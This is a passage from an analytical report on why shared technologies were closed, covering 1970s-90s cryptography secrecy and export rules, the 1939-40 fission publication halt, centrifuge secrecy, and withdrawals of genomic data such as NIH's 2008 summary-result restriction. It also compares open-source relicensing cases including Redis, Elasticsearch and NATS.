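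The government has never accepted the argument with which Bernstein won in 1999. It still states in its regulation that it controls encryption software because of the software's "functional capacity to encrypt information", not because of any ideas the software may convey.

The old limits also outlasted the policy because many website operators never removed software that supported the weak export keys. In 2015, fifteen years after exporters had stopped needing these keys, researchers showed that an attacker could trick some browsers and a large number of websites into using them.

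### Szilard and the fission papers

Nuclear physicists tried to restrict their own research before any government made them. In January 1939 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin reported that uranium bombarded with neutrons produced barium, a much lighter element. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch soon explained that the uranium nucleus had split. If each split, or fission, released more neutrons, those neutrons could split other nuclei in a chain reaction, which might power a bomb.

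Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, saw this danger at once. On 2 February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led the main French group, suggesting that physicists might have to avoid publishing such results. In March Szilard and Walter Zinn found that each fission released about two neutrons. Enrico Fermi, who obtained similar results, also at Columbia University, disliked secrecy but agreed to cooperate. Both groups sent their papers to the *Physical Review* and asked the editor to hold them.

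Joliot's group had already reported in *Nature* on 18 March that fission released neutrons, though not how many. At the end of the month, Szilard's ally Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris proposing that everyone delay publication. Joliot and his colleagues replied that the idea was reasonable but too late, because a news service had already told the American press about related work. They published their estimate of the number of neutrons on 22 April, and the Americans released their papers too. On 24 April, the chemists Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the German War Office that the new physics might lead to an enormously powerful explosive.

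One refusal was enough to end the effort to withhold fission research. A group that stayed silent while others published would have given up credit without keeping the findings secret, so each group had reason to hold back only if all the others did. By the end of 1939, physicists had published nearly a hundred papers on fission.

After the war began, Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, organised a committee under the National Research Council in 1940 to which journal editors could send sensitive papers. Authors agreed to delay publication, and the journals recorded when each paper had arrived so that nobody would lose credit for a discovery. Louis Turner of Princeton, for example, withheld until 1946 a paper suggesting that ordinary uranium could be turned into a new element suitable for a bomb. The scheme came slightly too late to stop Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson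 from announcing the first element beyond uranium in June 1940, which drew a protest from British scientists.

Szilard also persuaded Fermi not to publish measurements showing that pure graphite absorbed few neutrons and could therefore be used in a reactor. In Germany, Walther Bothe measured graphite that was probably impure and concluded that graphite was unsuitable. The German project relied instead on scarce heavy water. This may have been the greatest benefit of the physicists' silence. However, some German scientists suspected that Bothe's graphite was impure, and the cost of very pure graphite also counted against using it.

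The halt in publication allowed Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist, to infer correctly from public evidence alone that a secret project was under way. He had helped discover in 1940 that uranium can split spontaneously, and he expected foreign scientists to respond. In early 1942, while serving in the air force, he looked through recent American and British journals in a library in Voronezh and found nothing on fission, even from the leading researchers. He concluded that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin in April. Spies had already sent Moscow details of the British work, so his letter was not the only reason for the Soviet bomb programme.

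### Secret from birth, and the gas centrifuge

After the war, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made nuclear secrecy a legal duty in the United States. It created a category called "restricted data", which covered nearly all information about making nuclear weapons, producing the material for them, or using that material for power. Such information was secret from the moment somebody thought of it until officials released it, even if that person had never worked for the government. Inman later hoped to copy this rule, but nuclear secrecy had an advantage he lacked, because the most important nuclear work had taken place inside a secret wartime project.

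Courts have hardly tested the rule. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily stopped *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court ruled on it.

The U.S. government tried to make the gas centrifuge secret after part of the technology was already public. A centrifuge spins uranium gas at very high speed to separate the lighter uranium-235, which can fuel a reactor or a bomb, from the heavier and more common uranium-238. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer, had helped develop an efficient model while he was a prisoner in the Soviet Union. He later rebuilt it at the University of Virginia under a U.S. government contract, and his unclassified 1960 report described the machine in detail. That same year, the United States classified its further centrifuge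 work and persuaded West Germany and the Netherlands to do the same.

These countries could not recall Zippe's report, and several national programmes later started from machines of his type. But they protected the improvements that made centrifuges much more productive until Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer working for a Dutch subcontractor, took them. Khan had access to secret designs in the early 1970s and returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

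After India's nuclear test in May 1974, governments shifted their emphasis further from controlling knowledge to controlling goods. India had made the plutonium in a research reactor that Canada supplied for peaceful purposes, using heavy water from the United States. It could extract the plutonium partly because the United States and other countries had published much of the chemistry in the 1950s to encourage nuclear power. Seven supplier countries, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London in 1975 and published common export guidelines in 1978. They agreed to require inspections and to show restraint in selling plants that could make weapons material. Also in 1978, France withdrew from a contract to build such a plant in Pakistan.

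Pakistan turned to Khan's centrifuges and bought many of the parts from European firms, often as components that the control lists did not cover. It tested its first weapons in 1998. Supply controls made the work slower and more expensive, but a government with enough time and money could evade them.

### Four reasons for the difference

The cases differ in who could reproduce the work, whether it needed scarce materials, how much businesses wanted it and whether other states cooperated.

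| Attempt | People able to reproduce it | Scarce materials | Commercial demand | Cooperation between states | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography, 1977–1991 | A few dozen specialists, then more | None | Low but growing | Little needed at first | Papers appeared; many authors consulted the NSA |
| Cryptography, 1992–2000 | Any competent programmer | None | High | Partial | Weaker exports for several years, then retreat |
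| Fission papers, 1939 | Dozens of laboratories | Little for experiments | Almost none | None | Failed within weeks |
| Fission papers, 1940–1945 | Dozens of laboratories | Essential for a bomb | Almost none | Close between the wartime allies in the West | Mostly held |
| Centrifuges, from 1960 | Small teams of engineers | Uranium and special metals | Moderate | Several governments | Delayed the spread until designs leaked |
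| Nuclear supply, from 1974 | National programmes | Essential | Moderate | Most major suppliers | Slowed new programmes |

The number of people able to do the research affects whether a government can take it back, but less than it first appears. The *Christian Science Monitor* article "A 'threat' to free research" pointed out that any competent mathematician in the relevant fields could do the work that worried the NSA. Anyone who had read the RSA paper needed nothing more from its authors, unlike a geneticist who depends on an archive for genomic data. Yet secrecy about fission research failed in 1939 and mostly held in 1940, although about the same number of laboratories could do the work in both years.

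Cooperation best explains that change. The war gave American and British physicists a common enemy and governments willing to support their silence. A lack of cooperation also helps explain the retreat on encryption, since an American limit on key length achieved little if European companies could sell longer keys. But cooperation was not enough to protect the centrifuge, because a single employee with access to the designs could undo several governments' efforts to keep them secret.

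Access to scarce materials probably made the largest difference to what a country could do with published knowledge. By the 1950s the basic principles of a fission bomb were public, but building one still took kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and the factories that made them were expensive and hard to hide. Governments could therefore limit the use of this knowledge even after losing control of much of it. Encryption required no scarce material, so anyone with the instructions and a computer could use it.

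Cryptography gives the clearest evidence about commercial demand, because encryption never required scarce materials. Inman recalled that in the 1970s the main buyers were governments and drug dealers. Strong systems spread more slowly than he had expected, and foreigners encrypted less of their traffic than the NSA had feared. The controls became hard to defend in the 1990s, when banks, shops and software companies needed encryption to do business online.

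Demand alone is not enough to end secrecy, though. Power companies wanted enriched uranium, but they could buy the fuel without learning how to build a centrifuge, so they had little reason to oppose classification. Companies that wanted to encrypt their messages, by contrast, needed the encryption program itself. The export rules kept it from their foreign customers and offices, which gave a large industry a reason to lobby against the rules.

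These factors tended to occur together, and half a dozen attempts are too few to measure how much each contributed. The American government also cared more about stopping nuclear weapons than about stopping encryption, and was willing to give up more to do it. By the 1990s many officials had come to see strong encryption as protection for American businesses. Inman eventually agreed. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that if he faced the same decision again, he would ask how quickly researchers could make their systems available to protect American information.

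## What happened when genomic data was withdrawn?

Genomic data includes DNA sequences and the statistics calculated from them. In 1996 publicly funded laboratories agreed to publish human DNA sequence almost as fast as they produced it. Since then, companies have kept genomic data private to sell it, the US government has withdrawn some to protect the people who gave samples, and both China and the United States have limited foreign access for security reasons. Outsiders can replace a program by writing a new one, but to replace genomic data they have to sequence the DNA again or persuade other people to hand over their results. Celera and Myriad, two companies that restricted access, lost much of their advantage when outsiders did this.

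### The Bermuda Principles and Celera

The Human Genome Project was an international, publicly funded effort to read all of human DNA. In February 1996, about 50 scientists and officials met in Bermuda to coordinate the work at the invitation of the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity. According to *A Brief (If Insular) History of the Human Genome Project*, they agreed to put raw data on the internet immediately and give no one early access, and they pledged not to seek patents. A few groups worried that their governments or funders would refuse to comply.

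These commitments became known as the Bermuda Principles. *The Bermuda Triangle* quotes the meeting's report, which called for laboratories to release any assembled stretch of at least 1,000 DNA letters as soon as possible, and in some centres automatically every day. Finished sequence was to go straight to the public databases. One aim was to stop the few large sequencing centres from gaining a "privileged position" in exploiting the genome. *Sorry you asked?*, a legal history, reports that people at the meeting also often mentioned the pending patent applications on BRCA1 and BRCA2, two genes in which some mutations greatly increase the risk of breast and ovarian cancer.

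The principles bound only the laboratories in the project. Celera, a company founded in 1998, planned to sequence the genome faster and sell access to it. Celera could download the project's data and combine it with its own, but the project could not do the same with Celera's. When Celera published its draft genome in *Science* in February 2001, it put the sequence on its own website instead of in the usual public database. Academic researchers could download limited amounts for free if they agreed not to redistribute them, but companies needed a commercial agreement.

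Celera's restrictions did not last long, because the public project was sequencing the same genes. Williams explains that Celera kept control of a gene for up to two years, until the public laboratories sequenced it again. In 2005 the company gave up its subscription service and put its sequence data in the public database.

This is the only closure in genomics for which an economist has produced a good estimate of the harm. Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, compared genes that Celera had controlled with genes that had been public from the start. Celera's terms reduced later research and product development by about 20 to 30 percent, and the difference persisted after the restrictions ended. One likely reason is that genes studied less in 2001 gave later researchers less to build on.

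The estimate assumes that the same genes could have been public all along. It does not show that science would have been better off without Celera, since the competition probably sped up the public project.

### Myriad's private database

Myriad Genetics, a company in Utah, held patents on the two BRCA genes and used them to keep other American companies from offering the test. It therefore received almost all US samples and was better placed than anyone else to discover new variants. It had been adding variants to a public database, but began withholding them in late 2004.

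A laboratory can sequence a BRCA gene fairly easily, but it may not know what the result means. Many variants are harmless, and the best evidence about a rare one is usually what happened to other people who had it. *Big Data Sharing* reports that some professionals estimate that interpreting a genome costs ten times as much as sequencing it. A company that held most of the records could offer clearer answers than its competitors, even after it lost its patents.

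Myriad used this argument when it expanded into Europe, telling customers that its private data made a large difference to patients. *Our Shared Code* reports that the company said only 3% of its tests found a variant of unknown significance, compared with about 20% at most European laboratories. If the whole gap came from the database, about 17 more patients in every 100 got an unclear answer because their laboratory could not see Myriad's records. That estimate is probably too high, because the 3% figure is Myriad's own and laboratories may differ in whom they test and how much evidence they require before calling a variant harmless.

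In June 2013 the US Supreme Court ruled that nobody can patent naturally occurring DNA. Other companies quickly began selling BRCA tests, but they still lacked Myriad's records. Robert Cook-Deegan, a researcher at Duke University, pointed out that trade secrets, unlike patents, don't expire.

But Myriad had sent a report on every test to the doctor who ordered it. Clinicians began collecting these reports, removing the patients' names and submitting the variants to ClinVar, a public database run by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Other laboratories added their own results, and an international group of specialists called ENIGMA reviewed the evidence on individual variants. *BRCA Challenge* describes BRCA Exchange, a website that combines these sources with several others and lets anyone download the combined data.

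The reports contained Myriad's conclusions without most of the evidence behind them, so the volunteers recovered only part of the collection. The harm to research is harder to estimate than in Celera's case, because Myriad withheld data on the two genes from everybody and left no similar group of variants for comparison.

### How to find one person in a pool

The largest withdrawal of genomic data involved genome-wide association studies and was not motivated by profit. These studies look for the genetic causes of a disease by comparing people with and without it. Researchers examine hundreds of thousands of single nucleotide polymorphisms (SNPs), which are sites where a single letter of DNA commonly varies, and publish summary results, such as how common each variant was in each group. Scientists assumed that nobody could find an individual in these averages.

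Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, showed that this was wrong. They were mainly interested in forensics, where the police may want to know whether a suspect's DNA is among that of many people who touched a gun. Their method needs the suspect's own DNA profile, the frequency of each variant in the mixture, and its frequency in a reference population of similar ancestry. At each site *j* they calculated

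**D(j) = |Y(j) − Pop(j)| − |Y(j) − M(j)|**

Here Y is the frequency of one variant in the person, which is 0, 0.5 or 1 because people have two copies of most DNA. Pop is the variant's frequency in the reference population, and M is its frequency in the mixture. D is positive if the person's frequency is closer to the mixture's than to the reference population's.

Suppose a variant has a frequency of 0.5 in the reference population, and a person with two copies of it is one of 100 people in a pool. Their presence raises the pool's expected frequency from 0.5 to 0.505, so the expected value of D is 0.5 − 0.495, or 0.005. But the other 99 people are a random sample, and chance typically moves the pool's frequency by about 0.035 in either direction, seven times as much as the person does. A single site therefore can't show whether the person is in the pool.

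But the person's DNA shifts every site toward his or her own genotype, while chance shifts some sites one way and some the other. Adding up D over many independent sites like this one makes the person's effect grow in proportion to the number of sites, but the random error grows only with the square root of that number.

| Sites | Expected total if the person is in the pool | Typical random error | Ratio |
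|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | 0.035 | 0.14 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 1.1 | 4.5 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 3.5 | 14 |

For someone not in the pool, the expected total is zero. A total 1.4 times the typical error could easily be luck, but a total 14 times the typical error could not. The published test uses the same ratio, dividing the average of D by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of D divided by the square root of the number of sites.

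Homer and colleagues simulated pools of up to 1,000 people and found that 10,000 to 50,000 sites were enough to detect someone who had contributed between 10% and 0.1% of the DNA. They then tested the method on real samples mixed in the laboratory. In the pools of more than 40 people, it identified every contributor with no false positives. In mixtures of two people, it also flagged the contributors' close relatives, so a parent's DNA could reveal a child's presence. They discussed medical studies only at the end of the paper, where they warned that summary results do not completely hide who took part.

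### NIH removes its summary data

NIH, the main American funder of medical research, had recently begun requiring scientists to share data from these studies. NIH's *Modifications to Genome-Wide Association Studies (GWAS) Data Access* (2008) describes two levels of access. Anyone could download the summary results, but researchers had to apply for individual participants' records.

David Craig, who led the forensic research, and his colleagues told NIH about their findings in July 2008. *Good for Cops, Bad for NIH* (Couzin, 2008) reports that NIH scientists repeated the work and got the same result. NIH took the summary files off its public websites on 25 August, four days before Craig's paper appeared. Researchers could still get the files by applying and promising to keep them confidential. The Wellcome Trust and the Broad Institute, a research centre in Massachusetts, also withdrew data.

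The files covered more than 60,000 patients and had been public for about eight months. According to the Los Angeles Times' *DNA profiles blocked from public access*, 140 people or institutions had downloaded them in that time. NIH had no way to get those copies back. Officials who worried about cryptography papers already in print had faced the same problem.

NIH knew of no misuse. NIH (2008) noted in a fact sheet that an attacker would need to already have a detailed DNA profile of the target, with at least 10,000 SNPs, and that few people outside research could obtain one. The attacker would learn only that the person was in a study and perhaps in the group with the disease. But most participants had signed consent forms that promised privacy, and Elizabeth Nabel, who led NIH's oversight of these studies, told the newspaper that the agency preferred to be cautious.

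The public had little warning. Craig told Couzin that people had always asked whether anyone could "unpool" mixed DNA, so geneticists knew the question, but NIH had based its sharing policy on the assumption that no one could. Once NIH learned otherwise, it acted within weeks, because the files were on its own servers.

### How great was the risk?

Other statisticians soon found that the method worked less well than the first experiments suggested. In the laboratory, Homer and colleagues had tested only people who were in either the mixture or the reference group. They had not checked how often the method would flag someone who was in neither, as nearly everyone an attacker might test would be.

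Braun, Rowe and colleagues (2009), in *Needles in the Haystack*, tested this method with DNA profiles from a study of breast cancer. They set aside 200 women and formed two groups of more than 1,000 each from the rest. With about 480,000 SNPs and a threshold that should have produced 5% false alarms, the method wrongly placed 69% of the 200 women in one of the groups, mainly because neighbouring SNPs tend to be inherited together and so are not independent evidence. With only 50,000 widely spaced SNPs, false alarms fell to 21%, and the method still detected 96% of the women who were in the groups. The error rate was over 50% for other Americans of European descent, whose ancestry differed slightly.

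False alarms can far outnumber correct matches when few of the people tested were in the study. Suppose an attacker has DNA profiles of 100,000 people, of whom 100 took part. At the better of these error rates, the method would flag about 96 participants and 21,000 other people, so fewer than one in 200 of those flagged would have been in the study. Braun and colleagues calculated that the attacker would have to be at least 66% sure beforehand that someone took part for a match to make them 90% sure.

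They also identified a more realistic danger. An attacker who already knew that someone had joined a study, perhaps because the person had mentioned it, could use the method to tell with high accuracy whether that person was in the group with the disease. The standard threshold worked badly, but the scores of participants and outsiders were clearly different, so a better method might separate them.

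Visscher and Hill (2009), in *The Limits of Individual Identification from Sample Allele Frequencies*, calculated how well the best methods could identify a study's participants. The power to identify someone depends roughly on the number of independent SNPs divided by the number of people in the study. An attacker needs a ratio of about 6 to detect 80% of participants with a 5% false-alarm rate, and about 50 to detect 99% with one false alarm in a million. Human DNA has roughly 50,000 independent common SNPs, so an attacker could meet the first standard in studies of up to about 8,000 people and the second in studies of up to about 1,000. Both limits halve if the reference sample is only as large as the study.

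These limits assume ideal conditions, including a perfectly matched reference population, so they overstate what most attackers could do. They also suggest that not all data needs to be closed, since large studies are much safer than small ones and publishing fewer SNPs reduces the risk. In *Genomic privacy and limits of individual detection in a pool*, Sankararaman, Obozinski and colleagues set out to give researchers numerical guidelines for limiting what they release.

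### A temporary measure that lasted ten years

NIH had meant the 2008 restriction to be temporary, but it didn't hold a workshop devoted to reconsidering it until May 2016. By then the summary results had proved useful for much more than finding disease genes. For example, a doctor who finds an unfamiliar variant in a child with a rare, severe disease can probably rule it out as the cause if it is common among healthy people.

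Participants at a workshop run by NHGRI, the NIH institute that funds genomics, thought the restriction had greatly hindered research. *Workshop on Sharing Aggregate Genomic Data* (2016) reports that "orders of magnitude" more researchers used open collections than applied for controlled ones. One open collection, ExAC, received about 75,000 page views a week. These numbers show that an application process discourages use, but they don't measure lost discoveries, and nobody has estimated those for this closure as Williams did for Celera. Some scientists had predicted the problem in 2008. Brad Malin, who studied genetic privacy at Vanderbilt University, said in American Scientist's *DNA Research Commons Scaled Back* that the change would make work harder for ordinary researchers looking for correlations.

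The restriction may have harmed privacy in one respect. NIH generally supplied summary results only together with the individual records behind them. A scientist who needed a few averages therefore had to download detailed data on thousands of people, which created more copies that somebody could lose or steal.

Meanwhile, scientists kept publishing summary results in journals, and other institutions put their own collections online. Workshop participants heard of no privacy breach resulting from either practice. This is reassuring but not conclusive, since someone who checked whether a neighbour had joined a study would leave no trace.

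In September 2017 NIH proposed making most summary results public again. Three associations representing American universities favoured controlled access in a joint letter, described in AAU's *Associations Ask NIH to Clarify Policies on Genomic Data Sharing*. On 1 November 2018 NIH went ahead with a rule that gave anyone unrestricted access to summary results from most of the studies it supported, according to the University of Miami's *NIH Updates Management of Genomic Summary Results Under GDS Policy* (2018). Institutions could keep the restriction for sensitive studies, an exception like the one the workshop had suggested for research on subjects such as mental illness or drug abuse, or on groups that might suffer discrimination. Institutions had six months to request the exception for older studies, according to UC Irvine (2018).

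Part of the case for reopening was that an attacker must already have the victim's DNA profile, and has therefore already invaded the victim's privacy. Later research has weakened this argument. *Haplotype-based membership inference from summary genomic data* presented a way to detect a rare run of linked variants in a database without having anyone's profile. *Beacon Reconstruction Attack* reconstructed people's genomes from a service that reveals which variants a collection contains. An attacker could use a reconstructed genome to look for the same person in a second collection that covers only people with a certain disease. The reconstruction experiment used a collection of 50 people, and the attacker had to know that the victim was among them. The risk to a participant in a large study is probably still small, but greater than NIH had reason to think in 2018.

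### Limits on access by country

China has treated its citizens' DNA as a national resource since 1998, when it began to require official permission to send samples abroad. Under stricter regulations that took effect in July 2019, foreign organisations may not collect or store Chinese genetic material in China, and must work with a Chinese partner to study it. The partner must notify the authorities before giving foreigners the resulting data, and must submit a backup copy. Detailed rules from 2023 require an official security review before sequencing data from more than 500 people can leave the country.

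The United States later moved in the same direction. NIH first tightened security for everyone who used its controlled data. COGR's *Summary on Updates to NIH GDS Policy* (2024) explains that software developers who work with the data must now take security training and report any violation within 24 hours of learning of it. From 4 April 2025, NIH barred institutions in China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela from its controlled-access collections. A Justice Department rule that took effect four days later prohibits Americans from giving those countries, or companies and people closely tied to them, access to genomic data on more than 100 Americans. The rule applies even to data without names, but it exempts some federally funded research.

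The US government was worried that a foreign state could use the data for surveillance, blackmail or military purposes, or to help its biotechnology industry. Officials have published little evidence of such use. The extent of the harm to research is also unknown, but it is probably greatest for scientists in the excluded countries and for studies of rare diseases, which often need patients from many places.

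Controlled access made the American ban practical. NIH had adopted it to protect participants' privacy, but it also gave the agency a list of users and the power to refuse them. NIH cannot exclude Chinese laboratories from the summary results it reopened in 2018, because anyone can download them without applying.

### GISAID

Some of the worst disputes over access have been about viruses. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sharing bird flu samples because foreign companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. GISAID, a database that opened in 2008, was meant to reassure countries and laboratories with similar concerns. Its users must identify themselves, credit the laboratories that supplied the data and try to collaborate with them. Users may not pass the data on to people who haven't accepted the same terms.

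This brought in data that its owners might otherwise have kept to themselves, and GISAID became the main collection of COVID-19 virus genomes. But many scientists found the terms too restrictive. In January 2021 hundreds of them signed an open letter asking laboratories to put their sequences in fully open databases as well.

In March 2023 GISAID suspended access for several researchers who had found and analysed Chinese data from the Wuhan market where many of the first known patients had worked or shopped. The data suggested that raccoon dogs, which can catch the virus, had been at the market. GISAID said the researchers had broken its rules on working with contributors. The researchers denied this and said they had offered to collaborate. GISAID soon restored their access.

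GISAID could exclude particular scientists by closing their accounts, even though it had not changed its terms or removed its collection. Scientists who depend on it for new sequences have little protection against this. Unhappy users also can't copy the collection and run it themselves, as programmers do when they fork a project, because the terms forbid redistribution. Instead, they have to persuade thousands of laboratories to submit their sequences somewhere else as well.

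## What did the closures have in common, and what could be seen in advance?

In almost every closure that lasted, one organisation controlled who got the next version, and outsiders had no ready replacement. But many owners with that power never used it, so control is less useful for predicting whether an owner will close a technology than for identifying which owners could.

The table compares fifteen closures and attempted closures. "Next version" includes future data and research as well as software. The first warning sign is the earliest event that an outsider could reasonably have taken as a step towards closing. Facts that had been true from the start, such as a company's ownership of its code, do not count. Some triggers are inferences, because owners did not always give a reason.

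| Case | Who closed it | Trigger | Means | Control over the next version | Available substitutes | First warning sign to closure | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unix in teaching, 1979 | AT&T | Commercial value; fear for the trade secret | Stricter licence | Full | None until Minix in 1987 | 5 years (sales to businesses) | Held |
| IBM source code, 1983 | IBM | Unclear | Withheld source of new software | Full | Older source code | 14 years (separate pricing) | Held |
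| MongoDB, 2018 | MongoDB | Hosting by cloud companies | New licence | Full | Last open version | 1 year (sale of shares) | Held |
| Elasticsearch, 2021 | Elastic | Amazon's hosted service | New licence | Full | OpenSearch, after 3 months | 27 months (sale of shares) | Open licence restored as an option |
| Terraform, 2023 | HashiCorp | Smaller vendors' paid services | New licence | Full | OpenTofu, after 2 weeks | 20 months (sale of shares) | Too early |
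| Redis, 2024 | Redis | Hosting by cloud companies | New licence | Project, but not its outside programmers | Valkey, after 8 days | About 6 years (restricted modules) | Too early |
| Cal.com, 2026 | Cal.com | AI tools that find flaws | Withheld successor | Full | Older code; Cal.diy | 3 months (published flaw) | Too early |
| Fission papers, 1940 | Physicists and editors | War | Delayed publication | Spread over many laboratories | Repeating the experiments | About 1 year (Szilard's letter) | Mostly held |
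| Gas centrifuge, 1960 | United States and allies | An efficient published design | Classification | Partial | Zippe's report | Months | Held |
| Cryptography research, 1978 | US government | Public-key papers | Secrecy orders | None | Any specialist's own work | 9 months (Meyer's letter) | Failed |
| Encryption exports, 1992 | US government | Growing commercial use | Export controls | None | Foreign products; printed code | None; older rules applied | Weakening |
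| Celera's genome data, 2001 | Celera | Expected sales | Restricted website | Its own data | Public genome project | 3 years (business plan) | Abandoned |
| Myriad's variants, 2004 | Myriad | Value of its private records | Stopped sharing | Its own tests | None until doctors pooled reports | 8 years (patent applications) | Held |
| NIH summary data, 2008 | NIH | Homer's method | Controlled access | Full | Journals; downloaded copies | 1 month, and not public | Held |
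| NIH data by country, 2025 | US government | Rivalry with China and others | Controlled access; legal prohibition | Full | Open summary results | About 1 year (stricter security) | Too early |

Owners who closed a technology for commercial reasons did so at least a year after the first warning sign. Closures motivated by danger usually came within about a year of that sign, and NIH acted within weeks. Markets change slowly, but a single experiment can sharply raise the harm an owner expects. Hindsight exaggerates this difference, though. For example, IBM's separate pricing looks like a warning mainly because IBM later withheld its source code.

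### Technologies that stayed open

A list of closures cannot show what caused them, because the same conditions may have existed where nothing closed. The Linux kernel is a useful comparison because many companies depend on it and none has closed it. A three-month development cycle can involve more than 1,000 programmers from over 100 companies, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *Introduction*. Contributors keep the copyright to their code, so the kernel has thousands of owners.

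Because the GPL is a copyleft licence, a company that wanted different terms would need permission from every copyright holder, or would have to replace the code of those who refused. Jonathan Corbet, who wrote the documentation, thinks any such attempt would almost certainly fail.

PostgreSQL, a widely used database, has dispersed copyright too, but its licence is permissive. *Permissive by Choice, Permanent by Accident* argues that nobody can change this licence because every copyright holder would have to agree. That is right about existing code, but it would not prevent a closed successor because, as the same essay explains, anyone may modify PostgreSQL and redistribute the result under any licence. Kelley (2024), in *Redis Renamed to Redict*, makes this point about Redis, whose BSD licence was similar.

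A company could start selling a closed version of PostgreSQL, but it could not make the other developers work on it. Several companies pay people to work on the database, but none of them owns it or is responsible for its development, according to PostgreSQL's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Non-profit associations hold the trademarks, and an informal core team sets the technical direction. The closed version would have to compete with the free original, which would keep the name and most of the programmers.

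Redis and PostgreSQL both had permissive licences, made money for the cloud companies that hosted them, and drew programmers from many companies. The difference was that one company controlled the Redis project. When it changed the licence, the new terms applied to the official version, and the outside programmers had to start again under another name. Dmitrenko attributes PostgreSQL's stability to dispersed copyright, but the comparison with Redis suggests that dispersed control of the project matters more when the licence is permissive.

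Promises to stay open explain little of the difference between the projects that closed and those that didn't. PostgreSQL's developers say they are committed to keeping it open source "in perpetuity", but Redis made much the same promise about its core program in 2018 and later broke it.

The internet's basic protocols, the rules that computers follow to exchange data, are harder still to close. Anyone can read the specifications and write a program that follows them, and many people have. If one company withdrew its program, the other programs would still work. If it switched to secret rules, its customers could no longer communicate with everyone else. A company can build a closed service on top of the protocols, but other people can still use the protocols themselves.

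### What a foundation can block

Confluent could not relicense Kafka because a foundation owned it. The 2025 dispute over NATS was a harder test of foundation ownership, because Synadia, which had donated the project, said it did 97% of the work.

Dmitrenko credits the charter of CNCF, the foundation that runs NATS. Under that charter, a donor hands over the trademark. But Synadia had never completed the transfer, and Runtime's *Synadia backs down from CNCF trademark dispute* reports that CNCF took five years to notice. Synadia's lawyers called the company's earlier promise too vague to enforce, according to The Stack's *We want it back*. CNCF asked the US trademark office to cancel Synadia's registrations and made the dispute public. They settled about a week later. CNCF (2025) announced that Synadia would assign both registrations to the Linux Foundation, while CNCF would keep the web address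 and the code repositories.

The legal protection was therefore weaker than Dmitrenko suggests, and public pressure probably helped. The foundation also had no way to make Synadia's programmers stay. During the dispute it appealed for more maintainers, and The Stack wrote that it was very unclear who would maintain NATS if Synadia left.

A company can also leave a foundation's project and continue the work in its own fork. Grafana did this when it created Mimir from Cortex, a project it controlled under the same foundation. Foster gave this example in a talk, according to LWN's *Weekly Edition for September 11, 2025* (2025).

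CNCF's technical chief told Runtime that nothing like the NATS dispute had happened before in more than 200 projects. This good record is probably partly due to which companies donate their software, since a company that expects to close its product has a reason not to donate it.

### Six conditions, with and without closure

**The reason for sharing disappeared.** The Wright brothers stopped sharing once they expected to make money. But in Cornwall, *Lean's Engine Reporter* continued after the mining prosperity that had funded it ended. An owner with less reason to share may still continue out of habit or because stopping would save very little.

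**A rival made money from the technology.** Elastic closed Elasticsearch after Amazon began profiting from it. Amazon also sells hosted PostgreSQL, as do Google and Microsoft, and *Permissive by Choice, Permanent by Accident* reports that cloud companies contributed almost nothing to its core until recently. PostgreSQL stayed open anyway. Some of its developers may have resented the cloud companies' profits as much as Elastic resented Amazon's, but none of them could close the project.

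**One party controlled future versions.** HashiCorp controlled Terraform and closed it, but companies with this control often leave their projects open. In Dmitrenko's sample, 38 of the 61 projects under one company's control had no closing event. Hwaci, which employs all the developers of the database SQLite, has left it in the public domain since 2000. Hwaci sells documents that assure customers of their legal right to use SQLite, so a closed version would add little to this business.

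**Costs rose.** This is hard to test because HashiCorp and Redis complained about what they spent but did not show that it had risen. Security is a clearer example. Cal.com and NHS England closed their code because they feared AI tools would find flaws in it, whereas the UK government advised public bodies to keep theirs open by default. Synadia also complained that some organisations had stopped paying for NATS while still relying on it, but its attempt to take the project back failed.

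**Someone demonstrated a concrete harm.** Homer and colleagues' method led NIH to withdraw its summary results, but journals kept publishing similar results. Physicists also kept publishing on fission throughout 1939, after experiments had made a chain reaction plausible.

**States became rivals.** The 2025 ban on sharing NIH's controlled data with Chinese institutions followed years of worsening relations between the United States and China. Programmers from Amazon, Google, Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance still all worked on Valkey in its first six months, according to Foster's figures. An American foundation held Valkey, but its code was public, and the companies all wanted a free replacement for Redis. Rivalry gives governments a motive to restrict access, but they may not restrict every shared technology.

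### Enabling conditions and triggers

An owner usually cannot close a technology without control over its future versions. A government can partly replace this control with a law, as it did with export rules for encryption products. An owner may have this control for years before using it to close the technology. MongoDB, for instance, had the right to relicense its database long before it did so.

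The other five conditions can be triggers, because they change what an owner gains or loses by staying open. The attempt to close NATS had a trigger but failed for lack of sufficient control. SQLite's developers have had enough control to close it, but no strong trigger. War between states can provide both control and a trigger, as it did for the fission papers in 1940.

Dmitrenko's figures suggest that much of the pressure to close comes from investors. Among single-company projects, 23 of those with venture capital (46%) had a closing event, compared with none of the 11 without it. At the same rate, about five of those 11 would have had one. Dmitrenko says the data cannot show whether venture capital causes closures.

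Other triggers come from changes in technology. *The exploitation paradox in open source* (Brockmeier, 2026) reports on a talk by Richard Fontana, an open-source licensing lawyer. Fontana argues that disputes recur because technology creates new ways to use unequal rights, while the definitions of software freedom stay the same. One of his examples is hosting, which the GPL's conditions do not cover.

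If Fontana is right, a new technology can set off several closures in an industry at about the same time, even without a change in ownership. Dmitrenko counted eight closing events from 2018 to 2020 (2.7 a year) and ten from 2024 to May 2026 (4.2 a year). These counts are small, and with the same rate in both periods the expected counts would have been ten and eight, so the increase could easily be chance.

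### Which warning signs were useful?

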